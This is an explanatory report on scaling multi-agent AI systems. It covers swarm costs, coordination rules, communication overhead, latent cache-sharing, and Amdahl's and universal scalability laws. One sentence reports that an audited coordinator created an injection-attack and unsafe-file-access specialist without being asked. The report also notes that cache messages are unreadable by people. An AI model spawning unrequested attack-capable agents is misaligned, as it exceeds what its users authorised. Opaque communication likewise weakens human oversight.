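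The cost of the new swarm depended heavily on the choice of models. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own cheaper model:

| Planner | Worker | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The most expensive run cost almost eight times as much as the cheapest, for the same final score. Planning cost a similar amount in both, about $930 with Opus 4.8 and $1,190 with GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the cheapest run and $9,373 in the most expensive.

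The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to the price of the models. But it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens while the cheapest run used 2.6 billion, so the GPT-5.5 agents must also have read and written far more.

Lin concludes that a large project needs the best models at only a few moments, mainly for first dividing the task and making the important design decisions. The run with Fable 5 complicates this a little. Its planner cost slightly less than the Opus planner because it used far fewer tokens, but its workers used several times as many tokens and cost more than $1,300. Perhaps the shorter planning left more for the workers to figure out, though one comparison isn't enough to tell.

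### Coordination by design or by training

People at Cursor designed the rules of both swarms. Anthropic's engineers had done the same for Claude Research, Epoch AI's main example in August 2025. Their instructions specified which roles the model should create, such as a search agent and a citations agent, and how many agents it should start.

Epoch AI forecast that such rules would disappear. It compared them to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people used to add to their questions to make models reason better, before companies trained models to reason without being told. Epoch AI expected that, with enough computing power and trial and error, models would also learn to decide how many agents to start, how to divide the work and how to deal with conflicts.

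About six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, a model trained in roughly this way. Bhabra explains that the coordinator in its agent swarm has two tools for building a team. One creates a type of worker, with instructions the coordinator writes itself, and the other gives a worker of that type a task. In Doubleword's audit, which used a later version of the model, the coordinator created a specialist in injection attacks and unsafe file access without being asked for one.

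Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that score well. Moonshot kept the workers' weights fixed, which probably makes good delegation easier to recognise. If the workers were also improving, a better result could come from either better instructions or better workers.

The swarm finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6 to 78.4. Web research suits such a system well because agents can read different sources without interfering with each other. Training taught the model how to delegate, but an ordinary program still has to start the workers, keep their contexts separate and collect their results.

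Mollick (2026), who teaches and researches management, argues in *The Dot and the Swarm* that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Mollick had previously expected that people would have to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies, but by October 2026 thought this was wrong.

The main example is from September 2026, when OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. Its Codex system passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents within each group exchanged ideas on their own. Mollick saw something similar on a small scale. He asked Codex to brainstorm topics for an article, and it started three agents without any instructions about a team. When he described three teams in a few sentences,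 it started thirteen.

These examples are good evidence that models can organise themselves with little help, but weaker evidence that they do it better than a careful designer would, because neither includes a comparison with a designed group. Cursor's experiment compared two designs using the same models, and the better design cut merge conflicts by a factor of more than 70. Cursor's hand-written instructions didn't suit every model, though. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model reacted so strongly to literal and emphasised wording that its agents went into runaway spirals, and Cursor had no time to rewrite the instructions.

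For now, the best systems probably combine delegation by models with coordination rules set by engineers. In Cursor's new swarm, the planners decide how to divide the task and how far to subdivide it, while engineers provide the version control and the rules for resolving conflicts. Even a model that delegates well will run into trouble if its workers overwrite each other's files.

Self-organisation has also gone much further among the agents of one user than between the agents of different people. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) argues that a company gains no advantage as an organisation by giving each of its 10,000 employees a powerful AI, because each employee uses it separately.

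### When a single agent does better

A good organiser also knows when not to delegate. In October 2026, Anthropic advised many of its business customers to merge their specialist agents into one. It had compared designs at several large companies and found that a single agent frequently did better work than a team of specialists, often faster and at lower cost.

The single agent gets its specialist knowledge from "skills", which are sets of instructions that it loads only when it needs them for a task. It can look up tools the same way, so skills and tools don't take up much of the context window before then. A customer's questions about an invoice and a delivery then stay in one conversation, so no details get lost in a handoff between agents.

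Some of the problems with the specialist agents came from the companies that built them. KIberblick lists overlapping agents with no clear owner, and shared instructions that became contradictory as each team added its own rules. Each team also tested its own part, but nobody measured the overall result. One company with about a dozen specialist agents struggled to give customers a consistent experience. Another company's system became roughly twice as fast after the change.

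Anthropic doesn't name these customers, and much of its advice concerns systems that answer people's questions while they wait, which is very different from using billions of tokens to write a database. But teams aren't always worth their cost in programming either. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and their scores differed significantly in only one of four comparisons.

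Anthropic and Mollick both object to structures that people impose in advance. A model that can organise its own work might do all of it in one context window. Anthropic recommends separate workers when a single agent gets measurably worse because its context is too full, or when it has trouble choosing between its tools or has conflicting instructions. Better models might overcome these problems. Anthropic also recommends using several agents when parts of a task can run at the same time, each in a fresh context that can be discarded afterwards. A better model wouldn't remove that advantage.

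## What agents must tell each other, and what that costs

Agents whose work has to fit together must exchange information, and the number of pairs that might need to communicate grows much faster than the number of agents. N agents form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so expanding a group from 10 agents to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 499,500, an increase of about 11,000 times.

Most of those pairs never need to talk, and software can send one message to thousands of recipients at almost no cost. The expensive part is reading. Suppose every agent posts 500 tokens, or about 375 words, in each round of work, and everyone reads everything:

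| Agents | Pairs | Tokens each agent reads per round | Tokens the whole group reads per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5 million | 50 billion |

Messages from 1,000 agents fill a million-token context window in two rounds, and a single round of messages from 10,000 agents is five times the size of that window.

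A tree of coordinators avoids this. If each coordinator has ten subordinates, it reads 5,000 tokens a round no matter how large the group gets. A thousand workers need 111 coordinators, which together read about 555,000 tokens instead of 500 million.

The tree reduces reading by discarding information, since each coordinator cuts 5,000 tokens to 500. If 80% of the important facts survive at each of three levels, about 51% reach the final summary. With six levels, enough for a million workers, only 26% do. The 80% is an assumption, and a good coordinator will drop the least important facts first. But it can't always tell which those are, because a detail from one branch may matter only in combination with a detail from another. If the losses are independent, both details reach the top of the three-level tree only about 26% of the time.

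### The price of a message

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues measured the overhead of communication in small teams of agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same total token budget, so a team that used more tokens for messages had fewer left for reasoning.

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. A coordinator with workers took 27.7, and a coordinator whose workers could also message each other took 44.3. The extra messages did not measurably improve the success rate. Teams succeeded 46.3% of the time without them and 45.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

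The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where T is the total number of turns. By this formula, each agent in a team ten times as large takes about five times as many turns. The formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but it comes from averages over smaller teams, so its predictions for a thousand agents would be unreliable.

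The messages did have some benefit. Kim and colleagues tracked how often agents left out a fact that the work had already established. The rate was 16–25% for single agents and 24% for teams that didn't communicate, but only 8% for teams with a coordinator. So a coordinator can recover facts as well as lose them, at least when it has few enough workers to read their reports properly.

Anthropic points out that sending context takes an agent about as long as acting on it. An hour-long meeting may save people a month of wasted effort, but an agent takes as long to write 500 tokens of instructions as 500 tokens of code, so a coordinator may as well do a small job itself.

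Copying an agent together with its context removes the need for instructions, but only at the start. Once the copies have worked separately, each has information that the others lack, and they have to write reports to share it.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Even a small group of agents with little to read can fail to share what it knows. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists have long used to study groups of people. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four had favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that nobody else had, and these should have decided the matter in favour of the better one.

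Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model and counted how often the better option won a majority. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose it about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The models could therefore solve the problem, and the messages were short enough for everyone to read. For the group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its own fact was decisive and mention it, and the others had to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Groups of people fail in similar ways. Their discussions tend to return to what everyone already knows, and a person who knows something the others don't may keep it back, or drop it once the others agree.

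Making agents more willing to believe each other is only a partial solution. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The weaker models were too trusting and chose worse routes as the lies became more frequent. To work well in a group, an agent has to tell true surprising reports from false ones, often without being able to check them.

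The hidden-profile task is harder than most real work because Anthropic chose shared facts that mislead, whereas the facts everyone knows usually point roughly toward the right answer. The result for Mythos 5 also suggests that better models will have less trouble with the task. But even Mythos 5 did worse in a group of four than alone with all the facts, so splitting information among agents makes sense only when one agent can't hold it all or would take too long.

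### When merging falls behind

Agents can share facts without any of them combining those facts. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), Venkatesh and Cui argue that large groups are much better at producing ideas than at combining them, and call this gap the "integration bottleneck". They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked on questions, code, plans and reasoning problems.

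Venkatesh and Cui treat every intermediate result as a "claim". An agent can respond to a claim by delegating part of the work, revising the claim, contradicting it or merging it with others. Everything that descends from one original claim forms a "cascade". They divide the number of merges in a cascade by the number of steps that expand it, such as delegations and contradictions. This "merge conversion ratio" was 0.21 for short cascades in small groups, but 0.07 for the largest 1% of cascades in groups of 512 agents.

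The largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, and the largest merge grew roughly as N^0.42. By these exponents, the largest cascade in a group of 512 agents would be about 34 times as long as in a group of 8, but the largest merge would combine only about 6 times as many claims. The longest cascade in the dataset had 1,320 steps, while no merge combined more than 33 claims.

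Attention was very uneven. Claims that already had responses attracted more, and in large groups the most active tenth of the agents did about a third of the work. Of the most intensely active runs, 68% failed. Failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than successful ones, though hard problems may have caused both the contradictions and the failures.

Forcing agents to merge their work is a better test of cause and effect. Venkatesh and Cui wrote a program that monitors each cascade and, when merging has fallen too far behind, instructs the agents to combine what they have before adding anything new. In relative terms, this raised task success by about 2% when agents answered questions in a chain, and by about 12% when they made plans in a densely connected network. The bottleneck is therefore real, but it probably explains only a modest part of why these groups failed.

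The ratio of merges to delegations also needs careful interpretation. An efficient tree in which each coordinator combines ten reports has only one merge for every ten delegations, a ratio of 0.1. Venkatesh and Cui also used older, weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and artificially expanded the tasks to give larger groups enough to do. Newer models may merge more often, but they still have to read the reports they combine.

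### Searching instead of reading everything

People can use the web without reading its billions of pages because a search engine shows them only a few. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. In its system, ScaleMAS, agents publish finished pieces of work to a shared store, search it when they need something, and follow references from one piece to another. They never message each other and have no coordinator.

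Each message in the store contains a description of the subtask, the result, a short explanation and references to whatever the work built on. The description and result together can have at most 256 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the task. Nobody can edit or delete a message, and the store rejects any message that cites something that doesn't exist or doesn't explain what each reference contributed.

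A search returns at most k messages, and Qi and colleagues set k to 8. If each message is 500 tokens long, eight results come to about 4,000 tokens, whether the group has ten agents or ten thousand. Each result also includes links to related messages, which add to the reading but don't grow with the group.

Choosing the right eight messages is the hard part. ScaleMAS ranks each message by the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well its words match the search and one for a citation weight. A new message has a citation weight of 0. Each citation moves the weight 30% of the remaining distance towards 1, so three citations in quick succession raise it to about 0.66. All weights shrink by 2% at every step, so messages that are no longer cited gradually move down the list.

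Qi and colleagues compared ScaleMAS with four other arrangements. In one, the agents didn't communicate. In Multi-Agent Debate, every agent reads what all the others produce. In DeLM, all agents read one shared set of notes. In AOrchestra, a coordinator delegates to workers.

The agents worked on four tasks. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are scattered across a large collection of web documents. FATE requires proofs in abstract algebra that a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems. Qi and colleagues created the fourth task, Contradiction Audit, by altering the documentation of 16 software projects so that each contained 20 pairs of contradictory passages, which the agents had to find.

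With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, ScaleMAS improved as follows:

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 38.1% | 65.3% | not tested |
| FATE, easier version | 24.0% | 56.0% | just under 60% |
| Contradiction Audit, easier version | 4.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

The number of agents at which gains level off varies widely by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, gains stopped after eight agents, as they did for agents that worked separately. On FATE, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 16 agents, and the other 112 added only a few points. On Contradiction Audit, every doubling helped, up to 128 agents. Finding contradictions mostly requires covering a lot of text, whereas a proof may need an idea that none of the copies has.

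Having agents read everything worked badly. Increasing Multi-Agent Debate from 2 to 16 agents on BrowseComp-Plus raised its token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, but its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. Neither it nor DeLM found more than 7% of the contradictions, even with 128 agents.

In ScaleMAS, by contrast, agents saved each other work. A single agent took 304 turns on an average BrowseComp-Plus question, while agents in a group of eight took 205 each, so the group's total was about 5.4 times that of one agent. Kim and colleagues' formula would predict about 15 times for a team of eight. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the steep growth Kim and colleagues found probably occurs only with some ways of communicating.

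On three of the four tasks behind these scores, a group succeeds if any one of its agents gives the correct answer, so a group of 16 has 16 chances and never has to decide which answer to believe. To isolate the effect of communication, Qi and colleagues ran four agents that each had a private store. These agents scored 46.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 55.1% for four agents sharing a store and 38.0% for four with no store. About half of the shared store's advantage over no store came from agents reading each other's messages, and the other half from keeping notes.

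Contradiction Audit has a different weakness. It doesn't penalize false reports, so agents can report any pair that looks suspicious. The version that 128 agents worked on also has only 160 passages of about 1,000 tokens each, so a single model with a million-token context window could read them all at once. The task is a good test of how small agents pool information, but it doesn't show that using 128 agents is the best way to find the contradictions.

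Without the citation weights, the score of eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.0% to 40.8%, about the same as when the system picked matching messages at random. Other agents cited messages that named a document containing real evidence about twice as often as messages that named other documents. Here the tendency to build on popular work, which Venkatesh and Cui blame for uneven attention, helped the group find what was useful.

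It could also hide a fact like those in Anthropic's experiment. A decisive message that only one agent has written starts with no citations and may rank below popular ones. Agents also have to search for it, and may not know it exists. Qi and colleagues found that with eight agents, 24% of correct BrowseComp-Plus answers relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. With two agents, the share was 9%.

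A shared store also works well when agents crash, because no agent waits for another. When every agent had a 20% chance of missing each step, AOrchestra lost more than half of its score because everything depended on its coordinator. With ScaleMAS, eight agents that missed 80% of their steps still solved 22% of the FATE problems.

### Sending internal states instead of text

All of these methods use text, which the sender must write one token at a time and the receiver must process from the beginning. The sender also discards information whenever it picks a token. Its internal state reflects several possible continuations and how likely each one is, but the receiver sees only the one it picked.

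According to *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways for agents to communicate without text, one token can carry at most about 15–17 bits, while the hidden state behind it, a list of several thousand numbers inside the model, takes up more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because many of those bits may be useless to another agent and a longer text can carry as much information as needed.

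The most common approach is to send the KV cache, the stored results of processing a text, so that the receiving agent can continue as if it had read everything the sender read. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which agents also reason without words. At each step, an agent feeds its last hidden state back into the model instead of picking a token, after a small correction that makes the state resemble ordinary input. After up to 80 such steps, it passes its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text.

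Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS with teams of four agents, such as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running the same small open model. LatentMAS raised accuracy by up to 14.6% on nine sets of problems, compared with single agents and teams that communicated in text. It also produced 71–84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast.

The increase in speed is easier to interpret than the increase in accuracy. Averaged over all nine sets, teams that worked in a chain were only 2.8% more accurate than the same teams using text. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether even this gain came from the content of the messages by replacing the cache an agent was about to receive with one from a different problem. If the agents relied on the messages for information about the problem, the swap should have ruined their answers.

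On ordinary test questions, giving the receiver the wrong cache made almost no difference. With one 8-billion-weight model on medical questions, the wrong cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, while a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver apparently benefited from getting a normal-looking cache, even one about something else. Across the tests with this family of models, any benefit from getting the right cache was smaller than the 2.8% gain that Zou and colleagues reported.

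Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender made-up facts that the receiver needed and couldn't guess. With the right cache, the same model answered all the questions correctly, compared with 23–25% when the cache contained irrelevant facts, which is about what guessing among four answers would give. So the method does transmit information, but standard tests are a poor way to evaluate it because they contain questions the receiver can answer by itself. The transfer wasn't always complete, since another model in the study got only about 85% right.

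Sending a cache normally requires both agents to run exactly the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a trained translator between different models and reports better results than with text. However, when Cheng and colleagues ran their test with made-up facts on the released version, they detected no transfer. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) shrank such a translator from 956 to 13 megabytes and designed it for agents that have different text in their contexts. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times as fast as text and more accurate.

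For a large group, the main problem with sending caches is their size. Kimi K2.6's cache for 8,000 tokens is 280 megabytes, but the same tokens would be around 35 kilobytes as plain text. Text is slow to write and read but takes very little bandwidth to send. Sending caches also doesn't reduce how much each agent has to hold in memory. If 1,000 agents each sent the cache for 500 tokens to everyone, every receiver would need about 17 gigabytes for one round of messages.

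Researchers are working on smaller messages. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes chains in which each agent adds its own cache to everything it received, so messages grow in proportion to the number of agents unless they are compressed. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending the cache of only one of the model's layers. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents send only selected parts of the cache and mostly keep their performance.

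People also can't read a cache. An engineer who wants to know why a group of agents made a mistake can search their messages if they are in text, but would need special tools to interpret their internal states. Liu therefore recommends text wherever people need to check the work or agents from different organisations have to cooperate. Internal states are better suited to closely linked agents that run the same model and need to be fast.

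### Pooling what copies learn

Genewein and colleagues suggest that identical copies could also pool their training updates. Each copy would train on what it had seen, producing a small change to each weight. A program would then average the changes across all the copies and apply the result to each one. This would avoid filling any copy's context window.

Companies routinely use this averaging to train large models. They run many copies on different batches of data and combine the changes at each step, and they can train agents on many parallel attempts at a task in much the same way. But this normally happens before a model goes into use, and it is much less clear that agents could share discoveries this way in the middle of a job. Training usually needs many examples and some measure of success, whereas an agent's discovery may be a single fact, such as why a particular test keeps failing.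 Agents could probably share that more reliably by writing one sentence in a shared store.

The copies would need to start with the same weights, because changes that suit one model may not suit another. The updates would also be large. A full set of changes to Kimi K2.6 could take up half a terabyte, as much as its weights, although training only a small part of the model would reduce this. The copies also couldn't go long without averaging, because once their weights differed, the chips would have to read another half a terabyte for every agent with a fully separate version.

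## Steps that cannot be done in parallel

Even if agents could share everything they know instantly, some of them would still have to wait for others. Nobody can test a program before someone has written it, or interpret an experiment that is still running. Extra agents don't make such a sequence of steps faster, so as a group grows, the sequence takes up a larger share of the project's total time.

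### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced this problem in the 1960s. People expected the ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer with 64 processors, to be 64 times as fast as a single processor, according to *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, an essay by a programmer who works with several agents at once. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out that real programs wouldn't speed up that much, because parts of them have to run in order.

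Suppose that a share s of a task's work, the serial fraction, consists of steps that must happen one after another, and that N agents can divide the rest evenly. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole task, the group needs s for the serial part and (1 − s)/N for everything else. The speed-up is the time one agent needs divided by the time the group needs:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

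If s, the serial share of the work, is 5%, 100 agents finish 16.8 times as fast as one. Using 10,000 agents raises the speed-up only to just under 20. It can never exceed 20, because the serial 5% would remain even if the rest took no time.

For a million agents to achieve even half of the ideal millionfold speed-up, at most about one millionth of the work could be serial, or one hour in 114 years. Some forecasts instead assume that N agents achieve as much as one agent working N^λ times as long. This rule sets no upper limit on the speed-up, so for very large groups it predicts a far larger speed-up than Amdahl's law does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an attempt to estimate λ for AI swarms.

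Amdahl's law also assumes that agents waste no effort. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts it by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency below 1, partly because agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is easy to misunderstand. At 50% efficiency, 100 agents count as 50, and the speed-up falls from 16.8 to 14.5. The maximum speed-up is still 20, but it takes twice as many agents to reach any given speed-up below that.

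Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which describes groups that take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. If 100 agents spend 5% of their time on serial steps and the rest on separate jobs, they do about 95 times as much work as one agent would in the same time. A collective could therefore be very productive across thousands of projects and still take months to finish any one of them.

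Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team got 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on each other. The researchers treated 90%, 50% and 20% of the work in these versions as parallel, so under the law five agents could work at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

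When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, parallel tasks sped up the most and serial ones hardly at all, as expected. But even the most parallel tasks had a typical speed-up of only about 2.2 times, well below the limit set by Amdahl's law. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the prerequisites were ready.

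### When adding agents slows the work down

Amdahl's formula can't explain a team that is slower than one agent, because in the formula an extra agent never slows the work. Engineers saw the same kind of slowdown in the 1990s with database servers, whose speed peaked at around 8 to 12 processors. A server with 32 processors could be much slower than one with eight. Whenever one processor changed something in memory, the others had to discard their old copies, and the messages about these changes overloaded the processors' shared connection.

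The computer scientist Neil Gunther added this cost to Amdahl's law. The result is the universal scalability law:

speed-up = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

*Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) applies the law to groups of robots and describes α as competition for shared resources and β as the overhead of keeping the robots consistent with each other. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction.

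Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.0001, and a job would keep one agent busy for a week. Each additional agent then adds about a minute to the job, because the others have to stay consistent with its work.

| Agents | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up by the universal scalability law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | just under 20 | 0.95 |

A group of about 97 agents would finish the job fastest. A group of 1,000 would need about 25 hours, almost 17 of them spent on staying consistent, and a group of 10,000 would be slower than a single agent. The best size is √((1 − α)/β), so if β were a hundred times smaller, the best size would be ten times larger.

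These parameters are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. The programmer mentioned above estimated 12% for α and 3.2% for β in work with four agents on four separate projects. The formula then gives a speed-up of 2.29 for four agents and 2.20 for eight, though the programmer doesn't report a trial with eight, so that figure is only a prediction. Both slowdowns arise because the programmer has to plan, review and switch between projects. *The Orchestration Tax is You* likewise treats human judgement as the serial fraction, because extra agents only lengthen the queue of work waiting for review. A collective that checked its own work would avoid that particular queue.

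The idea that extra workers can slow a project down is older than Gunther's formula. In 1975 Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. He argued that new people have to learn about the project from those already working on it, and that a bigger team has to communicate more. Copying an agent together with its context would remove most of the training, but the copies would still have to communicate to keep their work consistent.

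Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built eight web applications. Total token use kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, as expected when more agents share the same job, and then rose again. That rise is better evidence for Brooks's law than the growing total, because each agent was using more tokens on a smaller share of the job. Token use doesn't measure time, though, so eight agents weren't necessarily the fastest team.

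Brooks recommended a "surgical team", in which specialists support one lead. Wu and colleagues tried a version with a coordinator and specialised agents. It roughly matched other systems in quality and token use but took longer to finish.

Large collectives have the best chance of avoiding the formula's β term, because it assumes that every agent must stay consistent with every other. Overhead should grow much more slowly if the agents use a tree of coordinators or a searchable store. Engineers can also lower α, as Cursor did when it replaced Git's locks. Even if both terms were near zero, the group would still have to do the task's own serial steps in order.

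### The longest chain

A task graph describes a task more precisely than a single serial fraction does, because most work is neither strictly serial nor perfectly divisible. The graph has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. A step can start once all its prerequisites are finished.

Suppose ten parts of a program take two days each to write, combining them takes three days, and testing takes four. One agent needs 27 days. Ten agents need nine, because they can write the parts at the same time but must then combine and test them in order. More agents could not finish sooner, because the longest chain of dependent steps (writing a part, combining and testing) takes nine days. Dividing the total work by the length of the longest chain gives the largest possible speed-up, which here is three. Marcus' *Optimal Agent Scheduling System* uses this kind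 of calculation to choose how many agents to run.

A task graph can also leave out dependencies. Two parts of a program may not need each other's results but still have to use the same names and formats. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes this into account and divides the graph into layers of steps that could run at the same time. Running a layer in parallel takes as long as its slowest worker, plus the time workers spend rediscovering what the coordinator already knew and the time needed to reconcile their results.

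SquidAgent uses several workers only if the longest step plus the overhead of splitting the work is clearly shorter than doing the steps one by one. For example, four steps of 1,000 tokens each take 4,000 tokens in sequence. In parallel they take 1,000 plus the overhead, so splitting them takes longer if the overhead exceeds 3,000. The system compares tokens because models are bad at predicting how long they will take, and tend to give the time a human engineer would need.

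To reduce the overhead, SquidAgent gives each worker a copy of the coordinator's context and writes down shared conventions before the work starts. On nine tasks it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Slow workers become a bigger problem as layers get wider. If each worker has a 1% chance of stalling, a layer of a hundred workers has a 63% chance of at least one stall, and a layer of a thousand is almost certain to have one. Computer engineers deal with this by giving a late task to a second machine and using whichever result arrives first. If two independent workers did every task, a layer of a thousand tasks would have only about a 10% chance that both workers stalled on the same task. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that letting agents pick up unfinished work also helped. The slowest agent was then typically 1.4 seconds behind the average, compared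 with 2.6 seconds when each agent had fixed tasks.

### A simulated search for better AI

Research is harder to draw as a graph because each result suggests new things to try. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated this process with graphs based on two real searches for better ways to train AI models, one for language models and one for image generators. Chai proposes such simulations as a rough way to find the best structure for a swarm.

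A typical simulated graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, like the language-model search. It starts with a baseline recipe for training a model. Every later step tries a variant of an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several. Recipes that were big improvements get more variants. Improvements become rarer in later layers. Near the start, about five in six variants beat the recipe they came from, but in the last layer only about one in three does. Steps also take longer, from 1 unit of time at the start to 10 in the last layer.

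A single agent works through the graph one step at a time. In Chai's "standard swarm", each agent works until no step on its own list is ready, and the coordinator then assigns a fresh agent to a step that is ready. Chai measures progress by coverage, which is the share of steps the agents have finished, and by best score, which is the value of the best recipe among those steps.

Chai's formulas imply a limit on how fast any swarm can reach full coverage. Done one at a time, the steps of a typical graph take roughly 3,000 units of time. A chain through all 17 layers takes about 94, so even unlimited agents could finish only about 30 times as fast as one. They would also have little to do near the end, because the deepest layer has only three or four steps, compared with around 90 in the widest.

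This especially limits the best score, because the best recipe is usually near the bottom of the graph. In simulated graphs of this size it is 94% of the way down, the same as in the real language-model search. Reaching it takes about 16 successive steps and more than 80 units of time. A large swarm can try the many early variants quickly, so its coverage rises fast, but it can't reach the best recipe much sooner than it could finish the whole graph.

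Extra agents could instead restart the search from the beginning. Separate attempts explore different graphs, some more promising than others. On Chai's scale, which has a maximum of 1, the best recipe scores 1 in only about a tenth of comparable graphs, but about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95. Ten independent attempts would therefore have about an 84% chance of including at least one such graph. They would take ten times as much work as one attempt but about the same amount of time, so the extra agents would improve the result without speeding up the search.

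The general model is based on only two searches, both from AI research, where trying variants of a recipe is common. The search for a mathematical proof or a new drug may have a very different graph. The simulation also fixes the odds that a variant will be an improvement, though a better researcher would presumably choose better variants.

### What shortens the chain

Faster models shorten every step that consists of thinking. High speed is expensive, as the test with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips showed, so it makes sense to reserve it for steps on the longest chain. In the Amdahl example with a serial fraction of 5%, 1,000 agents are 19.6 times as fast as one. Running only the serial steps five times as fast would raise that speed-up to about 91.

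Making the model faster helps much less when part of the serial time is spent waiting for something other than a model. Suppose 5% of a task's time is serial, and half of that is waiting. Making the model think five times as fast would reduce the serial part to 3% of the original time, so the task could run at most about 33 times as fast, however many agents were used.

Computation can sometimes replace slow laboratory work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, a job that used to take laboratories months or years. But some simulations also have many steps that must run in order. A program that simulates the motion of atoms usually advances about a femtosecond at a time, so simulating one microsecond takes around a billion steps, each of which starts from the result of the previous one.

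Agents can also guess a result and start on the next step before the result arrives. Draft models speed up text generation this way. A research group could prepare for both possible outcomes of an experiment and discard half of the preparations. But the number of agents needed to cover every outcome grows quickly. With two possible outcomes per step, 20 steps have about a million combinations of outcomes, so a million agents preparing for one combination each could look only 20 steps ahead.

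Agents that prepare for an experiment's possible results before it finishes have less work to do if they predict well, because they can ignore unlikely outcomes. An agent that predicts each result with 90% accuracy has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. But preparing ahead requires knowing roughly what the possible outcomes are, and the most valuable experiments often have results that nobody expected.

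Some steps take the same time however many agents are waiting for them. A chemical reaction may take six hours, and heating the mixture to speed it up may ruin it. Training a large model is also sequential, since each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips can shorten a training run up to a point, but more agents can't. A laboratory can run many reactions or training runs side by side if it knows in advance what to try, but it has to run them one at a time if each depends on the result of the last.

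### Whether smarter agents could get around the limit

Petkov, who builds software for AI agents, argues that AI can't escape these laws because they are "not engineering limitations but mathematical proofs". This is true of Amdahl's law if the task graph stays the same, but less true of the universal scalability law, which models one kind of overhead using parameters that people have to measure and can often improve.

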